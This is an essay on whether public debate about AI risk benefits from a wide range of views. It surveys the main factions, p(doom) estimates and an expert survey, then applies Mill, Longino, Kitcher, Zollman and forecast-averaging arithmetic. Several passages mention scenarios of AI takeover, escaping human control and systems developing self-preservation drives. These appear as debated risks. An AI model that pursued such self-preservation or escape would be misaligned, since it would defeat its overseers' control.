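# The value of a wide range of views in public debate about AI risk

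## The range of positions and what is claimed for it

The question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity reached a wide public only in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the most heartfelt objections to the March letter came from researchers already working on the harms of AI, who thought it directed attention to speculation while companies were doing damage in the present. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) treats that exchange as the visible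 part of a dispute that began several years earlier.

The debate about AI risk has since drawn in company heads and politicians, most recently when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic caused new alarm in September 2026. Some people expect AI to kill everyone, others expect it to transform medicine and living standards, and several groups think both misunderstand the subject. This report considers what a society gains and loses by hearing all of them. Pluralism is the view that a debate should continue to include several serious and differing positions. A pluralist need not think them equally likely to be right.

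Much of the dispute concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, as the Black Death did. People who worry about existential catastrophe put great weight on the difference, because humanity could not learn from a mistake that caused its own extinction.

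### The positions and who holds them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nate Soares, its president, expect AI to cause human extinction, a thesis they state in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system ends up pursuing, and that a machine far more capable than humanity would get its way. A critical review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, reports that they find this about as obvious as that a leading chess program would beat a human, and sums up their policy as "ban or bust". Opponents call people with such views doomers, a contested label that is usually an insult and is applied broadly. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions, *The AI safety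 debate is confusing*, describes the label as aimed at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, many of whom have turned from global poverty to AI.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural-network methods behind current AI, think the danger is serious but that research, regulation and restraint can still reduce it. Hinton worries most about systems that surpass human intelligence and act on their own. Bengio stresses that capabilities are growing unpredictably while no one knows how to ensure that a very capable system's goals are compatible with human ones (the alignment problem). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares the worry but builds the technology because he thinks cautious developers should be among the leaders. He joined the calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

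Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology". They don't mean to belittle it, since they count electricity as a normal technology too. They argue that inventions change the world only as fast as organisations absorb them, which takes decades and leaves time for familiar kinds of regulation and repair. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI.

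Present-harms critics hold that harms already under way deserve attention first. The best known are the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper on the faults of language models. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares rival visions of AI, lists surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias among the harms such scholars emphasise. It also reports their view that these harms cannot be understood apart from power and inequality.

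A sceptic here is someone who doubts the arguments for catastrophe, whether or not they are hopeful about AI in general. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that even a very intelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself or to rule. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, similarly argues that people who fear catastrophe are projecting onto machines a drive for dominance that evolution gave to some animals and that intelligence does not itself produce. LeCun is also an optimist, someone who expects the benefits of AI to far outweigh the harms and thinks catastrophe is very unlikely or avoidable by ordinary means.

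Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, goes further and treats delay as the real danger. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed and that fears for humanity's survival are overblown. People who want faster AI development sometimes call themselves effective accelerationists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has recently become a leading opponent of a slowdown.

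### Why one line from doom to optimism misplaces people

News outlets often arrange these positions along a line. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) puts Amodei at one end and Huang at the other. But Amodei runs a company that is advancing the technology, and he estimates that a good outcome is much more likely than a terrible one. A single line combines four questions that have separate answers: how likely a catastrophe is, how powerful AI will become, how soon, and what anyone should do about it.

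Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to remake the world, while Gebru and Narayanan and Kapoor do not. On policy, Yudkowsky and Gebru both want governments to restrain AI companies, and Andreessen does not. A higher estimate of the risk does not always go with a more cautious policy. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to seek a pause, and differences above that level as mostly irrelevant to action. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at up to 25% and has kept building AI.

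Some political positions on AI are hard to place on a scale from pessimism to optimism. Texas Public Radio describes a joint appearance in September 2026 at which Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, demanded restrictions on AI. Bannon's faction worries about jobs, child safety, the power of technology firms and the loss of traditional values. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI more capable than people in every domain) and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and no AI technology for China.

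*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, an essay from 2023, sorts the disputants into doomers, boosters and "realists", who worry mainly about what powerful people will do with AI. On almost any question, two of the groups side against the third. The essay's example is the Munk Debate of 2023, in which Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them for conflicting reasons. LeCun thought AI would be hugely beneficial and expected engineers to solve its problems, while Mitchell doubted that it would become capable enough in the near term to pose such a threat.

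Dividing the debate into three factions is an improvement, though readers of the essay soon found people who fell between them. Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power. The heads of the large laboratories agree with Yudkowsky that the danger is real but disagree about how hard it is to avoid, so the scheme needs a separate axis for difficulty. LeCun fits poorly with the boosters on the speed of progress, since he has long doubted that language models lead to human-level intelligence. According to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety and others in terms of ethics, security or economics, so two speakers may share a worry without noticing.

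Bristow and colleagues make a careful case against dividing the debate into two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment". According to the stereotype, people in the Ethics camp care about bias and inequality, see society as the root of the trouble and think AI is overhyped, while people in the Alignment camp care about extinction, see a technical problem and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues found that both sides want regulation, blame competition between firms for many dangers, and doubt that companies take their responsibilities seriously. Many people hold a mixture of views that fits neither stereotype. When they are sorted into camps anyway, society loses what the paper calls "surprising validators", people who say openly that the other side is right about something and so help each group understand the other.

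The paper does not show that the division is imaginary. It lists real differences, starting with the chance that AI systems escape human control, which one side considers substantial and the other negligible. It traces disputes over money, urgency and even good faith to that disagreement. How likely this loss of control is counts as a crux in the strict sense, a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind about the main issue. The two sides also weigh values differently. Alignment is closer to protecting the greatest number, including future people, while Ethics is closer to putting the worst-off first. Because the paper withholds some references to protect individuals, outsiders cannot check all of its account of the grievances. Bender rejects the picture of a split for another reason. In a 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted, she objected that "schism" implies the two sides were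 once united, and in her view they never were.

### What p(doom) measures

People still place views on AI risk along a single line partly because p(doom) seems to provide a scale. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand in online discussions of AI risk, and journalists took it up in 2023. Grey and Segerie list a dozen estimates, including more than 95% for Yudkowsky, 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Hinton, 10–25% for Amodei, less than 0.01% for LeCun and zero for Andreessen. They warn that many of these people gave no time frame, that "doom" covers different events, and that the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

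Christiano's entry shows how much the definition matters. The 46% is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that he put an AI takeover at 22% and the death of most humans within those ten years at 20%, with 11 of those 20 points coming from a takeover and the rest from other causes, such as more destructive war. He gave all four figures on the same day, and someone could quote any of them as his p(doom). He added that the numbers are good to about half a significant figure and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The philosopher William MacAskill gives 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and about 8% for the same result from other uses of AI.

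Conditions make as much trouble as definitions. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists several readings of the term, including death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it does. A simple identity connects the last reading to the others. If catastrophe can come only from superhuman AI, then

p(catastrophe by year T) = p(superhuman AI by T) × p(catastrophe by T, given superhuman AI by T).

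Suppose Anna thinks superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Ben is sure it will arrive by then but puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, but news of rapid technical progress should raise Anna's figure towards 50% and leave Ben's unchanged. A person can also hold a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100, which is roughly the position of someone who thinks today's methods will stall and their successors will be hard to control.

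Some speakers give the odds of catastrophe on the assumption that governments and companies will try to prevent it, and others give the odds if nobody does. Hinton has given 10–20% as his considered figure, after allowing for the opinions of others, and more than 50% as his own unadjusted impression. Published lists usually omit this gap, which matters here because it shows how much other people's views changed his estimate. Even people who use the same definition and date may have different outcomes in mind. *Taboo P(doom)* contrasts a person who expects machines to strip humans for their atoms with one who expects a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and life may be pleasant. The two might report the same number, but their scenarios would need quite different remedies. The figures do show that informed people disagree enormously, since no choice of definition reconciles Yudkowsky's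 estimate with LeCun's, but they are a poor guide to how far apart two people in the middle of the list are.

### What Field's survey found

Surveys of what experts believe come closer to explaining why they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from the safety literature, and their agreement with nine statements, before and after reading a short text.

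The answers fell into two groups. Respondents who believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the second group, which Field calls "uncontrollable agent", the belief that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control went with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These are correlations between answers, and the respondents did not divide neatly into two camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

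Respondents who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) The term refers to the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

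That inference goes further than the data support. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23 in size, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry have a reason to read the safety literature, so concern may produce familiarity. The concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could just as easily argue that concern comes from knowing less about machine learning. There were very few safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Every average that Field reports for the group is a whole number of sevenths, which is consistent with seven people. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and nine in ten people refused, so many who were uninterested in the subject may be missing. The reading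 exercise assigned people at random to three warnings or a neutral news article, and the page of argument produced no clear change in the experts' beliefs.

### Three kinds of diversity, and what people claim for them

People who ask for a range of views may want different conclusions, with some speakers who expect ruin and others who expect abundance. They may want different concerns, so that discrimination, unemployment, concentrated power and extinction are all discussed. Or they may want different methods and backgrounds, such as those of an engineer who reasons from the faults of existing systems, a philosopher who reasons about the limits of very advanced ones, a sociologist, or a worker managed by an algorithm.

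These differences do not always occur together. Two graduates of the same programme can reach opposite conclusions while sharing every blind spot, and television will still present them as a balanced panel. A computer scientist and a historian who arrive separately at the same worry give more reason to believe it than two computer scientists would. Present-harms critics object, as Bristow and colleagues report, that the safety community draws on a narrow set of elite universities and on mostly white, male and affluent people. This objection to the community's make-up would stand even if its members disagreed about everything. Some differences of method lie deeper than training, and evidence about today's systems does not settle them. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* traces disputes about AI to prior views on what a mind is, how knowledge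 grows, how to act under uncertainty, whether intelligence carries values with it, and how well markets absorb shocks.

Supporters of pluralism make three claims for it. The first is that a range of views is better for finding the truth, because rivals look for errors that friends overlook and independent estimates can correct one another. The second is that it prepares the public better. Preparedness means measures taken before harm occurs that make it less likely or less severe, and nobody will fund such measures until someone has described the danger. Supporters hope that calmer voices will then keep the warning from causing panic, meaning fear that leads to flight, fatalism, violence or rushed policy and does not reduce the danger. The third is that disagreement guards against groupthink, in which a group agrees too early because its members value unity or standing above testing the shared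 view. This can happen in a circle of people who all expect doom or in a company whose staff all expect to get rich.

One objection to a wide range of views is that it confuses people and delays action. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes how the confusion might arise. In its example, two experts agree that AI carries risks the public does not understand. One compares talk of present injustice to worrying about third-class cabins on a ship heading for an iceberg, and the other replies that the iceberg is science fiction. Each accuses the other of wasting time, and the audience gives up on both. This is conjecture, and the essay cites no measurements of any audience. The objection about delay has a precedent in climate policy. Field notes that doubt about the science held back governments, but adds that undue alarm does harm too. Whether a delay counts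 as a loss depends on what is delayed, and people disagree even about the same case, since Andreessen would welcome a year's delay to a restriction on AI that Yudkowsky wanted immediately.

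## How rival views help a community find errors

The claim that rivals notice errors that friends overlook is much older than AI. Its best-known defence is in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considers whether a society should ever silence an opinion that nearly everyone thinks false. Mill was arguing against censorship by law and by social pressure, and few people propose to ban views on AI risk. His reasons still apply, because they concern what listeners lose when they stop hearing an opinion for whatever reason.

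### Mill's four grounds

Mill gives four reasons not to silence an opinion. First, it may be true, and anyone who rules this out is claiming to be infallible. Second, if it is false, it may contain part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Third, even when the prevailing view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Fourth, they eventually forget what it means and repeat the words without acting on them.

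Mill thought people could correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, since they usually have to argue about what the facts show. We have little experience that bears on whether humanity would keep control of machines far more capable than itself. Researchers can study existing systems and test some of each side's assumptions, but nobody can run the decisive test in advance and then undo the results.

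Neither Yudkowsky nor LeCun can claim that experience has refuted the other, so the first ground for hearing both, that either may be right, seems stronger than ever. But the same is true of every opinion that no one can test, including many worthless ones, so this ground is a reason to let people speak but doesn't show how much attention they deserve. Dissenters in a laboratory science who are right can eventually win by producing a result, but a correct prediction of extinction may be confirmed only when nobody can use the information.

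Mill also anticipated a reply common in the AI debate, that some opinions do harm whether or not they are true. Some people think talk of extinction distracts the public from real injuries, and others think reassurance makes the public careless. Mill answered that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion and needs discussion as much as the opinion does. It is hard to judge whether warnings of extinction do more harm than good without first judging how likely they are to be true.

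The lack of an experiment weakens the second ground least, because most positions on AI combine several separate claims. Yudkowsky could be right that developers cannot choose a trained system's goals, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how slowly organisations adopt inventions. Someone who listened to only one side would miss one of these claims. These claims are also easier to investigate than the conclusions they support, since economists can measure how fast firms adopt AI and computer scientists can examine how trained systems behave. One side may still be right about the main question and wrong about several smaller ones, so the truth need not lie halfway between them.

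The third ground concerns how well people understand their own reasons, so it doesn't depend on experiments. Field's survey lends it some support, since experts who barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence still had opinions on whether people overstate the risk of catastrophe. As a remedy, Mill thought people should hear an opposing case from someone who believes it and defends it in earnest, because they will not feel its full force in a summary by their own teachers. A safety researcher who knows Gebru's views only from other safety researchers hasn't done this, nor has a critic who knows doomers only from jokes about them.

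Mill's fourth argument for free discussion in *On Liberty* is that a belief can lose its meaning for the people who hold it if nobody challenges it. This can happen with p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who has said "10%" in a dozen interviews may no longer know what they would do differently if the figure were 1%. An opponent who asks what follows from the estimate makes them work out again what it means in practice.

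Mill says little about how long rival views take to correct an error. He rejects the comforting idea that truth always defeats persecution. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people will keep rediscovering a true opinion over the ages, until it appears at a time when it can survive.

### What makes criticism change minds

A community can contain plenty of dissent and learn nothing from it. The American philosopher of science Helen Longino argued that individual scientists cannot see all of their own assumptions, especially those that everyone around them shares, so objectivity has to come from a community whose members criticise one another. She set out four conditions for such a community in 1990 and revised them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Rolin (2021) lists the revised conditions as publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of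 intellectual authority.

Venues are places where people can publish criticism and expect it to be valued as much as original research. The AI debate has many places to speak, including academic conferences, blogs, company reports and podcasts, but people who follow one kind may never see criticism that appears in another.

Uptake means that people respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it. Outsiders find it hard to detect, since a courteous reply can look like uptake when nothing has changed. Hinton's willingness to lower his estimate of the risk in light of other people's opinions is a small example of uptake.

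Shared standards give critics and the people they criticise some common basis for judging criticism. The two sides need not agree on every standard, and they can criticise the standards too. Suppose a philosopher argues from what any agent with goals would want, and an engineer asks to see the problem in an existing system. If neither accepts any evidence the other could produce, adding more speakers will not help. They would do better to look for a crux, a specific claim on which their disagreement depends.

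Equality of authority means that an opinion should prevail because of the arguments for it, not because of its holders' political or economic power. Longino added "tempered" in the later book because a community may reasonably listen more to people who know the subject. This condition is awkward to apply to AI because the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that profit from them, so the same people have both expertise and economic power. Expertise in building a system is also different from expertise in predicting how a society will use it.

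Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement among people about standards that depend on their context. She accepts that Longino gives a good reason for wanting a diverse community, but thinks the reason is political, when it was supposed to be about knowledge. A community could meet all four of Longino's conditions and still agree on something false. The objection is stronger where no experiment can check the agreement. Longino's conditions are more useful for explaining how a mistake could last in a community that lacks one of them. To show that diversity helps people find the truth, one must explain how it changes their chances of finding it.

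### How many people should work on the less likely idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher begins by imagining a moment in 1787. Just before noon, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist simply followed the evidence, they would all change sides as soon as they heard the news. Each would be reasoning well, but the community would be badly run because nobody would be left to explore a theory with almost an even chance of being right.

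In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology, even if the evidence at the time made their choice unreasonable. Geologists later accepted that continents move.

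How large should the minority be? Take an invented example in which ten researchers can choose between two programmes for keeping advanced AI under control. Only one of the programmes can succeed. If n researchers join the first and m join the second, the chances of success are

first programme: 0.6(1 − 0.7^n)

second programme: 0.3(1 − 0.7^m).

With unlimited staff, the first programme could reach a 60% chance of solving the problem, and the second 30%. Each researcher added to a programme closes 30% of the remaining gap between its current chance and that maximum. Because the programmes cannot both succeed, the chance that the community solves the problem is the sum of their two chances.

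| Researchers on the first | Researchers on the second | Chance the first succeeds | Chance the second succeeds | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The best division is six researchers on one programme and four on the other. The tenth researcher on the first programme adds less than one percentage point to its chance of success, while the first researcher on the second adds nine. Even with eight people on the worse programme, the community does slightly better than if all ten choose the same one.

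For curves of this shape, Kitcher shows that the best number for the first programme is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, and k measures how quickly the programmes respond to extra people. With the invented numbers k is about 0.357 and the formula gives 5.97. The first programme would need a ceiling about 25 times as high as the second's before it made sense to put all ten people on it.

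The result depends on how a programme's chance of success changes as more people work on it. Kitcher also considers programmes that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. If a programme needs the whole community to realise its full chance of success, everyone should join the better one. The case for spreading effort is therefore weaker for very large projects than for research that a few people can pursue.

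Kitcher suggests that ambition could be enough to make some researchers choose the worse programme. Suppose that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone on the successful programme is equally likely to win it. If all ten researchers are on the first programme, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize, and one who moves to the empty programme has a 9% chance. A second researcher also gains by moving, but a third would lose. The group therefore settles with eight on the first programme and two on the second, which gives it a 72% chance of a solution. If all ten had put the prize aside and joined the programme they thought best, the chance would have been 58%. Kitcher adds that stubbornness and personal loyalty can have the same effect as ambition. On this account, someone who attacks the case for catastrophe partly to make a name may still do useful work. The mechanism requires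 the prize to be similar for either programme. If companies pay far more for research that helps them release a product, ambition will draw people to that research, whatever the community needs.

Kitcher's main model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when it appears. When he extends the model to rival theories, he assumes that only a true theory will overcome all of its difficulties, and calls this very optimistic. The assumption is even more optimistic for AI control, because a method might pass every test on today's systems and fail on a more capable one. A community that divides its efforts could end up with two promising methods and no safe way to choose between them. The model gives a good reason to spread research across several ideas, but little assurance that anyone will know when the problem is solved.

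Kitcher's model describes how people divide work. Optimists and pessimists who debate AI risk on television divide labour in his sense only if they also investigate different things.

### How shared bad luck can end an inquiry

People who start with different opinions may not keep them once they begin to compare results. Kevin Zollman studies this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model devised by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Doctors can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses it if that degree is above one half. Otherwise, the doctor uses the old one. After each round, the doctors update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, then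 choose again. They update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. They learn only from trials of the new treatment, because they already know the old one's success rate.

Zollman's example has four researchers, A, B, C and D, whose initial degrees of belief that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D therefore try it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a misleading result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

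If all four see both results, each multiplies their odds by (0.4/0.6)², which is 4/9. D's odds fall from 1.94 (0.66 to 0.34) to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The others' probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again and they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake. If D had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have kept trying the new treatment.

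Zollman then simulated small groups with three patterns of communication. In a ring, each agent sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring plus one agent who is linked to everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the ring was also the slowest and the complete network the fastest. Zollman found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of up to six agents. When users of the new treatment had a disappointing round, about four times as many agents changed their choice in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. In the sparse network, a few people learned of the disappointing results late or not at all, so they kept producing evidence that could persuade the others to return to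 the new treatment.

Zollman presents this as an alternative to Kitcher's prizes. His agents never have to work on an approach they believe is worse. They disagree for longer because they have seen different evidence.

The model applies to part of the AI problem, because a society learns about a method of testing or regulating AI systems mostly by trying it. If everyone drops a method after two discouraging reports, they will get no more reports about it. The model does not describe the danger of extinction, because its agents always survive to choose again.

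### How far the network result reaches

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that having researchers tell one another less, as Zollman's finding seems to recommend, would rarely help, even within his model. Zollman had set the success rates of the two options at 0.5 and 0.501, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and her colleagues reran the simulations with the better option's success rate ranging from 0.501 to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100 agents, and different amounts of data in each round.

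For ten agents who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from the ring even with Zollman's original success rates. In a complete network, 100 agents found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. In a ring, they found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the options are nearly equal, and that otherwise it slows learning.

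Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that sharing less evidence is an odd remedy when evidence is already scarce. A community can avoid giving up on an option too early by other means, such as having some members keep exploring it when it looks unpromising, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. Everyone can then still use all the evidence. This second remedy is much more attractive for public debate because nobody has to stay ignorant. Rosenstock and colleagues do not dismiss Zollman's effect altogether. They mention two laboratory experiments that found some evidence of something similar, and they agree that in all these models a community needs some diversity of belief for a time.

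It is unclear whether the AI debate falls within the narrow range. The inquiry is difficult, as the range requires, because the evidence about very advanced systems is thin and indirect. But the debate involves far more than ten people, and the two possibilities that matter most, safety and catastrophe, are far apart in value. Nobody knows which settings of the model correspond to the real community. Zollman himself writes in his later survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), that there is no single answer to whether more connections are good or bad for reliable belief.

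The same survey describes another way for a group to go wrong, which depends on what people share. In its example, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. You are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the first three people have all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two red, so their marbles and yours together are evenly split or favour red. The second person's announcement makes red seem slightly more likely. The third would have said red whatever they drew, so you learn almost nothing from their announcement. You say red, and so does everyone after you. If the first two draws were misleading, the whole group is wrong, even though its members may together have drawn enough marbles to get the answer right.

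Experiments with people in this situation largely confirm the group result. Some participants ignore the earlier announcements and go by their own marbles, and those behind them benefit. The problem would not arise if people announced what they had drawn as well as what they had concluded. Published values of p(doom) are announcements of conclusions. When Hinton gives only his adjusted 10–20%, others who adjust towards him are partly counting opinions that he has already counted. His unadjusted figure, and better still his reasons for it, tell them more. (Averaging forecasts raises a related problem, since it works best when the forecasts are independent.)

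In all of these models, the community should eventually stop disagreeing. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also keep scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Some dissent can damage inquiry in other ways too, particularly when someone pays for it. But the right answer in these models is usually fixed, while AI keeps changing. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, argue that when everyone takes the action that is currently best, they are slower to learn that conditions have changed. A community that had correctly agreed that one generation of AI systems was harmless would still need some people to look for danger in the next.

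### Whether there is time for a long debate

All the arguments so far work best when there is plenty of time for debate. Mill thought in terms of ages, and Zollman's most reliable groups are among the slowest. A dangerous technology may force a decision long before the truth is known, and a debate that would take thirty years to reach the right answer would be no help. Yudkowsky, who wants a ban now, has an obvious reason to raise this objection, as does anyone who thinks that a few more years of argument will mean losing the benefits of AI.

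Kitcher's treatment of rival theories allows the objection to be put exactly. One theory has probability q₁ of being true and its rival has q₂, which is slightly smaller, and the two add up to 1. If the whole community backs the likelier theory, it gains u₁ when the theory is true and loses u₁ when it is false. If the community divides, it has a probability p of settling the matter correctly, which is worth a smaller amount u₂, and otherwise it gains and loses nothing. Dividing is better when

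p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

In an invented example, the theories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, u₁ is 100, u₂ is 60, and p is 0.5. Dividing is then worth 30 and uniting is worth 10. If the answer will arrive only after companies have released the systems in question, and u₂ therefore drops from 60 to 10, dividing is worth only 5 and the community should unite behind its best guess.

The calculation changes again for AI risk. Kitcher assumes that the loss from backing the wrong theory equals the gain from backing the right one. If a mistake could mean extinction, the loss is far larger, and uniting behind a reassuring theory with a 55% chance of being true looks reckless. Kitcher also assumes that an unresolved dispute does no harm. That is reasonable for chemists, who can safely keep arguing about phlogiston, but wrong for AI if companies continue to build more powerful systems while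 everyone else argues. Much therefore depends on what happens during the debate, which is a policy question that can be decided separately.

A pluralist can reply that people do not have to agree before they act. Mill thought it absurd to refuse to act on an opinion merely because it might be wrong, and held that people may rely on an opinion when others remain free to contest it. A parliament, for example, can pass a law and continue to hear from the law's opponents. Kitcher applies a similar idea to research by distinguishing between believing a theory and pursuing it. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can still work on preventing it, because the community is safer if somebody does.

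People can also support the same measure for different reasons. The two camps that Bristow and colleagues compared do this with regulation. A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and another who puts it at 50% might both want independent tests before a company releases a powerful system. They can agree on the tests now, even if they continue to disagree about the risk for years.

Splitting effort between rival views works less well when everyone must live with a single decision. Ten researchers can split six and four, but the world cannot both build superintelligence and refrain from building it, and if nine laboratories stop while a tenth continues, there has been no pause. Someone has to choose for everyone, including those who disagree. A pluralist will usually favour the choice that is easier to reverse, in case the minority turns out to be right. That seems to favour waiting,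 because people can end a pause but cannot undo an extinction. Those who regard delay as the greater danger could answer that it also causes irreversible losses, since some patients would die before a cure arrives.

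## Estimating and deciding when forecasts of catastrophe differ widely

A government deciding for everyone must act on some estimate of the risk, but its advisers may disagree widely. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another at 50%, an obvious compromise is to act on the average, 30%. Simple algebra shows why this works better, on average, than picking an adviser at random.

### What averaging guarantees

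Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, calls the algebra the diversity prediction theorem. To measure a forecaster's error, take the difference between the forecast and the truth and square it. Then, for any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

The variance is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their own mean, and it is what Page means by diversity here.

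With a probability forecast, the truth counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the catastrophe happens. The adviser who said 10% has a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81, and the one who said 50% has 0.5², or 0.25, so their average is 0.53. The mean forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.7², or 0.49. Each adviser is 0.2 away from the mean, which makes the variance 0.04, and

0.49 = 0.53 − 0.04.

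If the catastrophe does not happen, the errors are smaller but averaging still gains 0.04. The average can easily do worse than the better adviser, as it does here, and the algebra doesn't show which adviser is better.

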